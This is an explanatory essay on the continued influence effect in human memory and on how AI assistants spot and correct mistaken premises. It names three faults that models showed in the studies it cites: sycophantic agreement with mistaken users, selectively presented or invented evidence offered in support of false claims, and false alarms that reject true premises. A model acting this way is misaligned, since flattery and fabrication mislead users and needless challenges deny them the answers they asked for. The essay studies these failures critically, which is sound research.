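# How AI assistants should correct users and themselves so that the correction lasts

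## Why a corrected false belief keeps its influence

A correction is a message meant to replace a false belief with a true one. AI assistants have to correct both users and themselves. For example, a user may ask in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. He won only one, so the question has a mistaken premise (a false claim built into the question), and giving only a year would not answer it. In other cases, the assistant gave a wrong answer earlier in the conversation and now has to replace something the user has already read and perhaps used.

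An assistant that corrects a user or itself has to do more than give the right answer. For about fifty years, psychologists have observed people understand a correction, remember it, and repeat it on request, yet still reason from the falsehood. They call this the continued influence effect. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes early cases from mock trials and social psychology. Experimenters told people to ignore inadmissible evidence, or what they had heard about someone's kindness or success at a social task, and found that the information still influenced their judgments.

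### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert's experiment became the template for most later work. They modified materials that the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had published in 1988 and gave them to 64 undergraduates at the University of Michigan. Each student read a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, about the investigation of a warehouse fire, and could not turn back to earlier pages. The fifth message falsely said that a storage closet on the premises held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. It did not state the cause of the fire, but it plainly suggested one.

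One group read in the next message that, according to a police investigator, the claim was wrong and the closet had been empty. Another group read the same correction much later, in message 12. A control group never read about paint or gas, and its fifth message described an empty closet. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages. Ten inference questions, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse the insurance claim, tested whether readers used the falsehood without asking about it directly. Two final questions checked whether readers had noticed any correction.

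All the students in the late-correction group recalled the correction that the closet was empty, as did 90.9% of those who read it immediately after the false claim. Yet the late group made an average of 2.7 references to the paint and gas as though they had really been there, and the immediate group made 3.5, compared with 1.0 in the control group. The difference between the two corrected groups was not statistically significant, even though the immediate group read the correction on the next page and had hardly any time to build conclusions on the false claim. Conclusions drawn before the correction therefore cannot be the whole problem. The students in the immediate group apparently used the withdrawn claim afterwards, when they needed something to explain the fumes and the explosions.

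The 1992 study had no group that read the falsehood without a correction, so it couldn't show how much the correction had helped. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added such a group in a study of 61 new students. Students who saw no correction made an average of 3.88 inferences consistent with the paint and gas, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one, a difference too small to count as reliable. Another group read that a shop across the street sold the same goods. Four in five of these students could later say what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 such inferences. Evidently, the falsehood kept its influence because it explained something, not just because students had paint and gas in memory.

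The same experiment shows that asking people directly reveals little of a corrected belief's influence. Across the three groups, 64.5% of the students referred somewhere in their answers to the paint and gas as if they had really been there, but only 13.1% named them when the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

In a second experiment in the same paper, with 81 students, a plain retraction (a correction that only says the claim is false) again had almost no effect. A retraction that also offered an alternative explanation, signs of arson, cut the inferences from 4.14 to 2.60. Later papers usually cite the fuller account of this work that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994.

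The groups were small, about twenty students each, which limits how much the exact numbers can tell us. But the effect is harder to dismiss because the fire they read about did not matter to them, and nobody's political identity or reputation depended on what was in the closet.

### Partial success, fading and backfire

A correction can fall short in three ways. Most often, it only partly works, and belief in the falsehood drops but stays higher than among people who never encountered it. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a review of the field by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), reports that direct corrections reduce people's reliance on a falsehood but frequently fail to eliminate it. A correction can also work well at first and then fade, so that belief drifts back towards its earlier level, which is called belief regression.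 Ecker and colleagues say that many corrections remain effective for several weeks, and some for less. Finally, a correction can leave belief in the falsehood stronger than it would have been with no correction, which is called the backfire effect. Researchers once worried a good deal about this, but Ecker and colleagues see a consensus forming that even corrections that contradict a person's worldview usually do some good.

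Each failure requires a different comparison to detect. Researchers can detect partial success only by comparing corrected people with people who never encountered the falsehood, and backfire only by comparing them with people who encountered it but received no correction. To detect fading, they need to test the corrected people again days or weeks later. An experiment without the right comparison can make a correction look better or worse than it was, which causes much of the disagreement over averages discussed below.

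### Rival explanations

Most theories assume that a false claim stays in memory after it is corrected. Ecker and colleagues explain that the claim and its correction coexist and compete for activation. The theories disagree about where this competition goes wrong.

On one account, a false belief keeps its influence because readers fail, while reading, to work the correction into their mental model of the story, a connected picture of what happened and why. To do this, they must notice that the correction conflicts with the original claim, hold both in mind together, and revise the model. If any step fails, they store the correction as a separate fact and the model stays the same. A plain retraction also gives them a reason not to revise it. If a story blames a fire on paint and gas, retracting that claim leaves the fire without a cause, and readers seem to prefer a wrong model to an incomplete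 one. The eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) fits this account. When the text explicitly reminded readers of the original claim, they relied on it less afterwards and could better recall the false cause, the true one and the retraction. One experiment also found that people with less working memory, the short-term store where the two messages would have to be combined, were more susceptible to continued influence, but Ecker and colleagues note that a later attempt did not replicate this result.

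On the rival account, the reader stores the correction as a sort of "false" tag on the original claim but fails to retrieve it when using the information. The claim can come to mind without the tag, but not vice versa. A question about explosions quickly brings back gas cylinders because they feel familiar, while remembering the retraction takes deliberate effort, which people often skip. In support, Ecker and colleagues cite findings that continued influence grows when the falsehood has been repeated, when participants are older, and when more time passes before the test. Each of these either raises familiarity or weakens deliberate recall. Brain imaging partly supports this account. Reliance on the falsehood was associated with brain activity while people answered the inference questions, but not while they read the correction. However, the pattern looked more like active recollection of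 the falsehood than a vague sense of familiarity, which fits poorly with the version of the theory based on familiarity.

For decades the evidence for the mental-model account was indirect, since nobody had measured the models. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) measured them in 435 participants in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. One source accused a company of dumping toxic chemicals, and a later source withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with low credibility. Half the participants learned who was speaking just before each statement, and the other half just after it, in both cases well before the final test. If continued influence arises only when people retrieve what they know, knowing the sources should affect their answers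 regardless of when they learned about them. If it arises from the model people build while reading, they have to learn about the sources in time to use that information in building the model.

Among participants who knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the accusation's continued influence and a credible retractor weakened it by about the same amount. Among those who learned the sources afterwards, neither had a detectable effect. Hey and colleagues also asked open questions right after the accusation and again right after the retraction to see how each participant understood the event. In both groups, the more of the accusation participants kept in their understanding of the event after the retraction, the more they relied on it at the end.

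This is the best direct evidence so far that incomplete updating matters, and it counts heavily against accounts that rest on retrieval alone. It doesn't show that the mental model causes the effect, because Hey and colleagues manipulated the credibility of the sources and only measured the models, using questions that overlap in content with the final test. They also used a single story, and they concede that participants who learned about the sources late may not have thought of them at the test. One unexpected result suggests that retrieval may still play a role. Among participants who knew the sources in advance, the model formed *before* the retraction still predicted the final answers directly, about as strongly as the revised model did. The old model apparently stayed available alongside the revised one. Ecker and colleagues already treated the two accounts as complementary, and that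 still seems right.

Both accounts assume that the reader accepted the correction, and Ecker and colleagues even build acceptance into their definition of continued influence. But some readers remember a correction and don't believe it, which is not a failure of memory. Someone who thinks the police investigator is wrong, or is covering something up, should go on mentioning the gas cylinders. Ecker and colleagues grant that discounting a correction from a source of low credibility can be quite rational, and the weaker effect of the blogger's retraction in the waterworks experiment fits the idea that readers consider who is correcting them. According to *Vaccination against misinformation*, people also tend to believe misinformation more than its correction no matter who retracts it. Some reasons for disbelief are less defensible. Corrections can cause discomfort that people relieve by dismissing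 them, and when a falsehood is tied to someone's identity, the correction may feel like an attack.

People go on using falsehoods even after retractions they rate as highly credible, so disbelief does not explain every case. But it may explain some of what earlier experiments counted as failures of memory, because experimenters who ask only whether participants noticed the correction cannot distinguish disbelief from a failure of memory. A reader who never connected the correction with the story needs a clearer link between them, while a reader who does not believe the correction needs a reason to believe it.

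A falsehood can also keep its influence through the beliefs people inferred from it, even if they remember and trust the correction. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 263 American adults a news article about a fictional fraud, then corrected it for half of them. They measured whether readers believed in the fraud and what they had concluded about the person accused, such as character traits and likely behaviour. The correction reversed the belief in the fraud more easily than the beliefs readers had inferred from it. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults and several formats of correction, found the same. Van Huijstee and colleagues offer an explanation that is as much logical as psychological. "This person did not commit this fraud" does not contradict "this person is dishonest", so readers can accept the correction and keep the second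 belief, even though it has lost its support.

The evidence is mixed on whether corrected false beliefs keep influencing impressions of people. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes some experiments in which a retracted accusation still affected how people saw the accused, and others that found no effect. One proposed explanation is that a retracted claim may last when it fits with everything else the reader knows about the person, as in a connected news story, and fade when it is one item in a list of unrelated behaviours. If that is right, the conclusions most likely to persist after a correction are those that fit with a person's other beliefs. A user who asks an assistant for help with a plan often has such conclusions. By the time the assistant corrects the false claim behind the plan, the user may have drawn several conclusions from it that the correction never mentions.

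### How much corrections achieve, and why the averages are in dispute

Meta-analyses estimate how well corrections work by averaging the results of many experiments. They usually report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If corrections have an effect of d = 0.4, corrected people's belief in the false claim is, on average, 0.4 standard deviations lower than that of people who got no correction.

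*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found that corrections had a large effect (d between 1.14 and 1.33), but that the falsehood's remaining influence was also large (d between 0.75 and 1.06). *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining influence, with a correlation of −.05, which was only just statistically significant and converts to a d of about 0.1. These two estimates of roughly the same quantity differ by a factor of seven or more, so the result depends heavily on which experiments are pooled.

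A sharper dispute began in 2023, when Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to science-relevant misinformation, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Its abstract concluded that debunking attempts were, on average, not successful. The original abstract reported an effect of d = 0.19, from 74 research reports and 205 effect sizes. Older citations use this figure, as does the preprint of a critique, *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*. The later exchange uses d = 0.11, from 75 studies and 245 effect sizes. The figure changed because Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes and set about correcting the article, not because of the critique, according to a footnote in *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, so the abstract's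 conclusion stayed the same.

Chan and Albarracín's number is an average of correction effects and persistence effects, with a minus sign before the persistence effects. Let M be the average belief in a falsehood among people who heard it, C the average among people who heard it and then a correction, and B the average among people who never heard it, all in units of standard deviation. The correction effect, M − C, is how much the correction reduced belief. The persistence effect, C − B, is how much of the falsehood's influence remained. If the pool has equally many of each, the average is half of (M − C) − (C − B). This is zero when C is exactly midway between M and B, which means that the correction removed half of the falsehood's influence.

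Simmons compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds, loses five, then averages the five pounds lost with the five not lost and wrongly concludes that the diet had no effect. When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect in the corrected data, both were clear, at 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published that October in the same journal as the meta-analysis, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) also attributed the null result to pooling two distinct types of effect.

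Chan and Albarracín answered in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They estimate the correction effect by itself at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50); Simmons's higher figure comes from a different statistical model of the same data. They write that they never meant to say corrections have no effect. By "debunking" they mean getting rid of a misconception, not just lowering belief in it. They pooled correction and persistence effects partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. Their registered aim was to find out which circumstances help or hinder corrections, and they wanted as many effects as possible for that. Each kind of effect, taken alone, also showed signs of publication bias. Studies of correction seemed to be missing cases in which correction failed, and studies of persistence seemed to be missing cases in which little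 persisted. The pooled effects formed a more symmetrical pattern.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because two sets of results skewed in opposite directions can look symmetrical when combined even if neither is trustworthy. The missing studies do suggest that 0.39 may overstate how well corrections work, which the critics would also have to accept. The pooled number is also easy to misread. A correction backfires, in the ordinary sense, only if C rises above M, and the pooled value can be negative without that happening. Chan and Albarracín come close to misreading it when they write that a negative value would signal backfiring. If a falsehood raises belief by one standard deviation and a correction removes 0.4 of that, the pooled score is −0.1, but people still believe the falsehood less than they would have without the correction.

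The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have read the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues judged that 35% of 52 papers citing it took it to show that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín counted only six in the same set. Most of the gap comes from papers that Chan and Albarracín agree used the study to call corrections ineffective, but which they excuse because the writers were referring to the pooled effect. That effect is easy to misinterpret for people who read only the abstract. Hu, Lu and Yang confirmed the arithmetic in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, where they reran the original data and code and got the same main results, though their further analysis pointed to less publication bias.

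The researchers disagree less on the substance than their exchange suggests. Two weeks after it, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) published a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. Its seven signatories include Albarracín and one of the critics, Swire-Thompson. Chan and Albarracín still worry, reasonably, that a small drop in belief may be too little to change what anyone does. Simmons goes further and tells readers not to cite any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments behind them differ too much for a mean to describe any of them. The direction of the effect is well established, but no meta-analysis can give its size for a particular claim in a particular conversation.

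### What "belief" can mean in a language model

All these experiments measured people. In a language model, "belief" can refer to at least three things. A model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, hold general knowledge, such as how many Nobel Prizes Einstein won. Its context is the text that the system feeds in for the current reply, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has added. Its output is the reply itself, which may not match either the weights or the context. A correction in the middle of a conversation normally changes only the context, so the next conversation begins without it unless the product saves notes and feeds them back in. The earlier error usually stays in the context too, above the correction, which resembles the way a falsehood and its correction coexist in human memory. Only tests on models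 can establish whether they also go on using a claim after someone has withdrawn it. A model's output also has a source of error with no counterpart in the warehouse experiment: sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may tell a mistaken user "you're right" and then give the correct answer to the same question in a fresh conversation, so its agreement is poor evidence of what its weights contain.

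## Deciding whether a user's premise needs correcting

An assistant has to identify a mistaken premise before it can correct it, and many claims that look false in a user's message are not mistaken premises. A user who asks what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize assumes that he won two. If the user had instead asked whether Einstein won two Nobel Prizes, they would have been asking the assistant to check the claim, and "no" would have both answered the question and corrected the user.

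A premise that is an opinion doesn't need correcting. If someone asks why Einstein was a greater scientist than Newton, the assistant can make the case or mention that others disagree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about the company's document on how its models should behave, gives a similar example. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the response marked as a violation begins by raising ethical questions about the venture.

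Users sometimes report a false belief that they don't share. A user who asks "My father thinks the Earth is flat. How should I talk to him about it?" does not need to hear that the Earth is round. A false premise in fiction isn't a claim about the real world, so a novelist who wants an acceptance speech for Einstein's second Nobel Prize should get the speech. Other claims are true on only one reading. "Why do football players carry the ball in their hands?" has a mistaken premise if the user means soccer, but not if they mean American football.

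The premises a user never states are the hardest to spot. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra et al., 2026), a study of patients' questions, gives the example of someone who has found a small bump in their armpit and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. An assistant could respond with an accurate list of treatments even though nobody has diagnosed lymphoma.

### Choosing a response

When an assistant finds a mistaken premise, it can decide whether the mistake matters by checking whether the right answer, or what the user will do with it, depends on the premise. For example, suppose a user thinks the Titanic was built in Southampton, when it was built in Belfast. If they ask how many passengers survived, the number is the same either way, so the assistant can answer as asked, perhaps with a few words about Belfast. If they are planning a trip to see the shipyard, the mistake matters because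 they would go to the wrong city.

Answering a question as asked works well when the premise is sound, the context is fiction, or the mistake makes no difference. It also saves the user time. But a user may reasonably take an answer without comment as confirmation of the premise.

An assistant can correct a false premise and then answer the question if it still makes sense with the premise replaced. If a user asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the assistant can say that he won only one and give the year. Saying only that the premise is false would leave the user without the information they came for.

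Asking first is better when the premise is ambiguous or its truth depends on something only the user knows. The extra turn is a large burden when the question is trivial, but a very small one before an action that is hard to undo. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

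Sometimes the assistant should answer the question that the user should have asked. Doctors call this redirection. In an example from Sambara and colleagues, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now all red, and asks how best to remove the splinter she thinks is in it. People with diabetes can develop serious foot infections quickly, so she needs to have the toe examined urgently. Even good instructions for removing a splinter could encourage her to treat it at home. Redirection overrides what the user asked for, so the assistant needs strong reasons to choose it.

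### How often models let a mistaken premise stand

Two datasets from 2023, CREPE and FalseQA, shaped the early research on this problem. CREPE took its questions from a Reddit forum, and FalseQA trained models on a mixture of sound and mistaken questions. Newer tests cover models that reason at length before replying, which might be expected to catch more mistakes.

Models catch more false premises when they reason before answering, but not many more. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries. The mildest asked neutrally whether the claim was true. The others assumed it more and more firmly, up to a demand for an article that supported the claim with citations. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed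 or stayed neutral. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five kinds of query, and between 37% and 70% when the query was a demand for an article.

Some of those failures are debatable. A student may want a one-sided article for a debate, and a model that writes one has not necessarily accepted the claim. Other failures are harder to excuse. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses that supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them. In 43% of cases the model had presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it had invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. In more than half, the reasoning expressed uncertainty but the response still supported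 the false claim.

The queries in that study came mostly from a language model. *MedRedFlag* is closer to real use. Sambara and colleagues built it from exchanges on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients' questions. GPT-5 summarised the question each patient asked and the question the clinician in effect answered, and flagged the exchange as a redirection if the two differed substantially. Of 33,090 usable exchanges, 1,103 ended up in the dataset. A physician who checked samples found 7 mistakes among 300 flagged exchanges and one missed redirection among 60 unflagged ones.

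The clinicians had redirected patients for several reasons. Some patients didn't realise how urgent their symptoms were, or wanted advice on something dangerous, such as an extreme fast. Others had misread a symptom or a device. One asked whether to call a doctor because a sleep-tracking ring had shown a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute. The clinician replied that the reading was probably wrong, since a person with that heart rate would be unresponsive. Others wanted predictions that nobody could make.

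Sambara and colleagues then gave 100 of the questions to five models and measured whether each response addressed at least one of the patient's false assumptions, and whether it still gave the patient what the original question asked for. Physicians wrote the second criterion separately for each question. For the splinter, any description of how to remove it counted, even if the response also advised seeking emergency care. In another test, the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false.

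| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still answered as asked | Still answered as asked when told the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88 of the 100 responses and answered the question as asked in 73, so it did both in at least 61. It had more trouble departing from the question than spotting the false assumption. Even when models were given a list of the false assumptions, they answered the original question as asked in a third or more of cases (last column). Physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 responses that addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

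Simple remedies had mixed results. Prompting the models to identify false assumptions before responding reduced how often Qwen answered questions as asked from 80% to 56%, but hardly changed how often GPT-5 did. Giving models passages from medical sources also made them answer as asked less often, but it made all five models less likely to address the false assumption.

The comparison with physicians needs some care because every question in the dataset is one that a clinician redirected. The physicians' score is therefore perfect by construction, and the study does not show how often doctors miss a mistaken premise. It also did not measure what patients would do with the models' responses. The models in use have also changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, a month after the study appeared. The most important limitation,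 which Sambara and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study does not measure how often models redirect patients whose questions needed no correction.

### What happens to sound questions

A model that objects to everything could get a perfect score on a test where every question has a mistaken premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) therefore tests methods for catching mistaken premises on both mistaken and sound questions. It uses four sets of questions, from search queries to questions about cancer, and models from several families. In many of the methods, the model lists a question's premises, checks each one, sometimes against retrieved documents, and then writes a response based on the results.

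In almost all the settings, methods that caught more mistaken premises did worse on sound questions. The table shows how large this trade-off can be. It gives the share of responses from Google's Gemini 3 Flash that earned the top score on the cancer questions, without retrieved documents.

| Method | Mistaken premise fully corrected | Sound question answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
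| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
| Prompt tuned on mistaken questions only | 97% | 21% |
| First decide whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues traced the trade-off to the checking step. They gave the models individual premises already extracted from the questions and asked whether each was true. On the cancer premises, Gemini without documents correctly rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. When it was allowed to reason first, it accepted only 25 of the true ones. No model in any set-up accepted half of the true premises. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject any premise they can't verify, treating a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

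Part of the problem may come from separating premises from their questions. In one sound question, a man said that his pregnant wife had breast cancer and that her oncologist had strongly recommended ending the pregnancy. From this, the annotators extracted the premise that termination is recommended as part of breast cancer treatment. That may well be true as a report of one doctor's advice to one patient, but it is much more doubtful as a general rule, and a checker given only the general version has some reason to reject it. The results were better on simple facts taken from a database, where Gemini with web search rejected 94% of false premises but also about 24% of true ones.

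To estimate how the methods would perform in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found mistaken premises in about 13%. They then weighted each method's scores, with 13% for questions with mistaken premises and 87% for questions with sound ones. Answering directly had the best weighted score.

That conclusion depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Even with equal weighting, the published percentages give Gemini about 4.6 out of 5 on the cancer questions, whether it answers directly or uses the prompt tuned on both kinds of question. If missing a mistaken premise about cancer is even slightly worse than needlessly questioning a sound one, the tuned prompt is better. Wang and colleagues note that mistaken premises may be more common in medicine and law than in general conversation, which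 would also favour checking.

A model can become more accurate on false claims without becoming less accurate on true ones. In the experiments by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Flash on both, from 72% to 73% on false claims and from 70% to 83% on true ones. It also made the smaller Qwen model more accurate on false claims (from 55% to 67%), but less accurate on true ones (from 77% to 70%), which looks like a general shift towards disagreement. A model can reduce both kinds of error by getting better at telling true claims from false ones, but not by simply disagreeing more often.

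### Why most corrections can be wrong

A false alarm is a correction of something that was true. Because most questions are sound, even a checker with a fairly low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than valid corrections. Suppose 5% of questions have a mistaken premise, and a checker catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound questions. Out of 10,000 questions, it catches 400 of the 500 with a mistaken premise and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. Only 400 of its 1,350 corrections, or about 30%, are right.

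In general, if *p* is the share of questions with a mistaken premise, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound questions that it wrongly flags, the share of its corrections that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change to the example | Right corrections | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
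| None | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Catches every mistaken premise | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of sound questions | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of sound questions | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 13% of questions have a mistaken premise | 1,040 | 870 | 54% |

Cutting false alarms to 1% makes four out of five corrections right, while catching every mistaken premise barely raises that share. Developers who test only on questions with mistaken premises are therefore measuring how many of those premises the assistant catches, which matters less here than how often it raises false alarms.

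The share of questions with a mistaken premise depends on where the questions come from. Wang and colleagues report 21% and 25% for two older collections of natural questions, and 13% for their own. *MedRedFlag* kept about 3% of the exchanges it examined, but that counts only cases in which a clinician chose to redirect the patient, and the filters removed some of those. The 5% in the example is therefore low for most of these collections, but the 10% false-alarm rate is optimistic. If a checker performed as Gemini did with web search on simple facts, and 13% of premises were mistaken, only about 37% of its corrections would be right.

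A second check on the flagged questions can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 320 correct corrections and 95 false alarms would remain, so 77% of corrections would be right. Independence is difficult to achieve because the same model asked twice will probably repeat its mistakes. The second check should therefore use something different, such as a source that wasn't used in the first.

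A checker can also do better by separating two kinds of flag that are counted together in the 30%. In some cases it has found good evidence that the premise is false, and in others it has only failed to find evidence that the premise is true. An assistant would make far fewer false corrections if it corrected the user outright only in the first case. In the second, it could say that it couldn't confirm the claim or ask where the claim came from, which would still draw attention to a doubtful premise.

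How sure an assistant should be before it corrects someone depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *B* be the benefit of correcting a mistaken premise, and *C* the harm of challenging a sound one. A correction is worth making if the probability that the premise is mistaken is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *B* and *C* are equal, the assistant should be more than 50% sure. At 30%, a correction is worthwhile only if *B* is more than about 2.3 times *C*. This probably isn't the case for a question about film trivia, but it is for the woman with the red toe, since a false alarm would mean an unnecessary trip to a clinic and a missed warning could do her much more harm. An assistant with low confidence can therefore be justified in raising a concern when missing a real problem would do serious harm, but not in presenting the concern as an established fact.

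False alarms can mislead users as well as annoy them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with news headlines and an early version of ChatGPT. When the model wrongly labelled true headlines as false, people believed those headlines less. Participants were judging headlines the researchers had chosen, and users may defend a premise of their own more firmly. But a false alarm is itself misinformation, and if the continued influence effect applies to it as it does to other falsehoods, some of the damage will remain even after the assistant retracts it.

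### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written rules address some of these choices. OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override only with explicit instructions. A novelist can therefore ask for a world in which Einstein won twice, but a user's confident tone should not change what the model presents as true. This rule is supposed to prevent the kind of drift that Sathyanathan and colleagues measured, in which agreement rose as users became more insistent. The same defaults include norms against sycophancy, which also matter when a user objects to an accurate correction.

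On August 18, 2026, OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". Naming the two separately makes sense because an unsupported premise may still be true, and the checkers that Wang and colleagues tested erred by treating such premises as false.

Anthropic publishes a constitution that explains the values it wants its Claude models to have. According to the company's announcement, the document offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. An assistant faces that trade-off whenever a frightened patient's question rests on a mistake, though compassion matters more to how the assistant tells the patient than to whether it does.

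These documents describe the companies' aims and are not evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI writes that its *Model Spec* usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

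## Wording the correction

Ecker and colleagues recommend correcting a falsehood in five steps: state the fact, name the falsehood once and mark it as false, explain why it is false, give an alternative explanation, and end by restating the fact. Experiments support some of these steps far better than others. Most of the experiments tested short written corrections of news stories, common myths or political claims, and hardly any involved an AI assistant, so applying their results to assistants requires inference.

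### Stating the fact first

Ecker and colleagues say it can help to lead with the fact, which gives the correct information priority. But they also cite a preprint suggesting that when there is no short, memorable fact to put first, a correction that starts with the falsehood can work at least as well. The evidence that order matters is therefore thin.

An assistant has a practical reason to lead with the fact anyway, since a user who asked a question will look for the answer in the first sentence. "Einstein won only one Nobel Prize" is short enough to go there. But if someone asks why heavy objects fall faster than light ones, the correction takes a few sentences about gravity and air resistance, and it may be clearer to start from the user's claim.

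### Naming the falsehood

Leaving a falsehood out of its correction seems to be riskier than repeating it, as Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues found in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (2021). Some writers leave it out because they fear making it more familiar. In one of the paper's experiments, 248 students read a series of short messages about a minibus accident. Most of them read early on that the passengers were elderly, and most of these students read a correction near the end. The correction either named the false claim or mentioned only that the police had corrected the earlier information about the passengers. Each of these came with or without the added fact that the passengers were middle-school children. Kan and colleagues asked six open questions, such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out, and counted the answers that relied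 on the passengers being elderly.

Another experiment, with 148 people, used a story that wrongly blamed a laundromat fire on clogged dryer vents. The alternative explanation was an electrical fault. This time the questions were multiple choice, and participants could pick more than one answer. The last column of the table covers the two control groups and the people whose correction dealt with the cause of the fire.

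| Correction | References to elderly passengers, out of 6 | Chose "elderly" on a direct question | Answers that included the false cause of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 97% | 87% |
| Vague, no alternative | 2.8 | 96% | 79% |
| Named the falsehood, no alternative | 0.8 | 38% | 74% |
| Vague, with alternative | 0.2 | 5% | 56% |
| Named the falsehood, with alternative | 0.2 | 7% | 62% |
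| Never read the falsehood | 0.0 | 2% | 62% |

In the minibus story, students who read the vague correction with no alternative relied on the falsehood as much as students who read no correction, presumably because they couldn't tell which detail was wrong. An assistant risks the same result if it warns that "some of the information in your question may be inaccurate" and leaves the user to work out which part. Naming the falsehood, which turned the correction into a plain retraction, cut the average number of references to the falsehood from 2.7 to 0.8.

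When the correction mentioned schoolchildren, also naming the falsehood made no difference. Kan and colleagues suspect that the word "children" was enough to tell readers that the passengers' age had been wrong. In a third experiment, about a burglary, naming the falsehood helped whether or not the correction gave an alternative. Only the version that did both reduced reliance on the falsehood to the level of students who had never read it.

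In their original warehouse study, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found no benefit from naming the falsehood. But in the eye-movement experiments in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, corrections worked better when they reminded readers of the original claim, which agrees with the newer results. In a conversation, the user has usually just stated the falsehood, so one more mention adds little to its familiarity. Ecker and colleagues advise repeating it only once, after a warning such as "It's a myth that...".

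### Explaining why the claim is false

Kan and colleagues did not test refutations, which explain why a claim is false. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) compared them with plain retractions in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*. For the myth that playing Mozart to children raises their IQ, a plain retraction would only deny the claim, while a refutation might add that the original study neither tested infants nor measured IQ.

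Swire and colleagues asked 93 students to rate how strongly they believed 20 myths and 20 facts, on a scale from 0 to 10. After rating each myth, the students read either a bare statement that it was false or that statement plus three or four sentences explaining why it was wrong or where it came from. They rated everything again immediately, half an hour later or a week later. The explanations reduced belief in the myths slightly more than the bare statements did, and answers to questions that tested belief indirectly suggested that the extra detail helped most after a week.

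A second experiment, with 109 adults over 50, found the same general advantage, and again detail helped most after a long delay. But among participants tested after one or three weeks, Swire and colleagues found that only those under 65 had benefited from the detail. The comparison was also slightly flawed because the plain retractions repeated the myth in full twice and the refutations only once, so some of the advantage may have come from less repetition.

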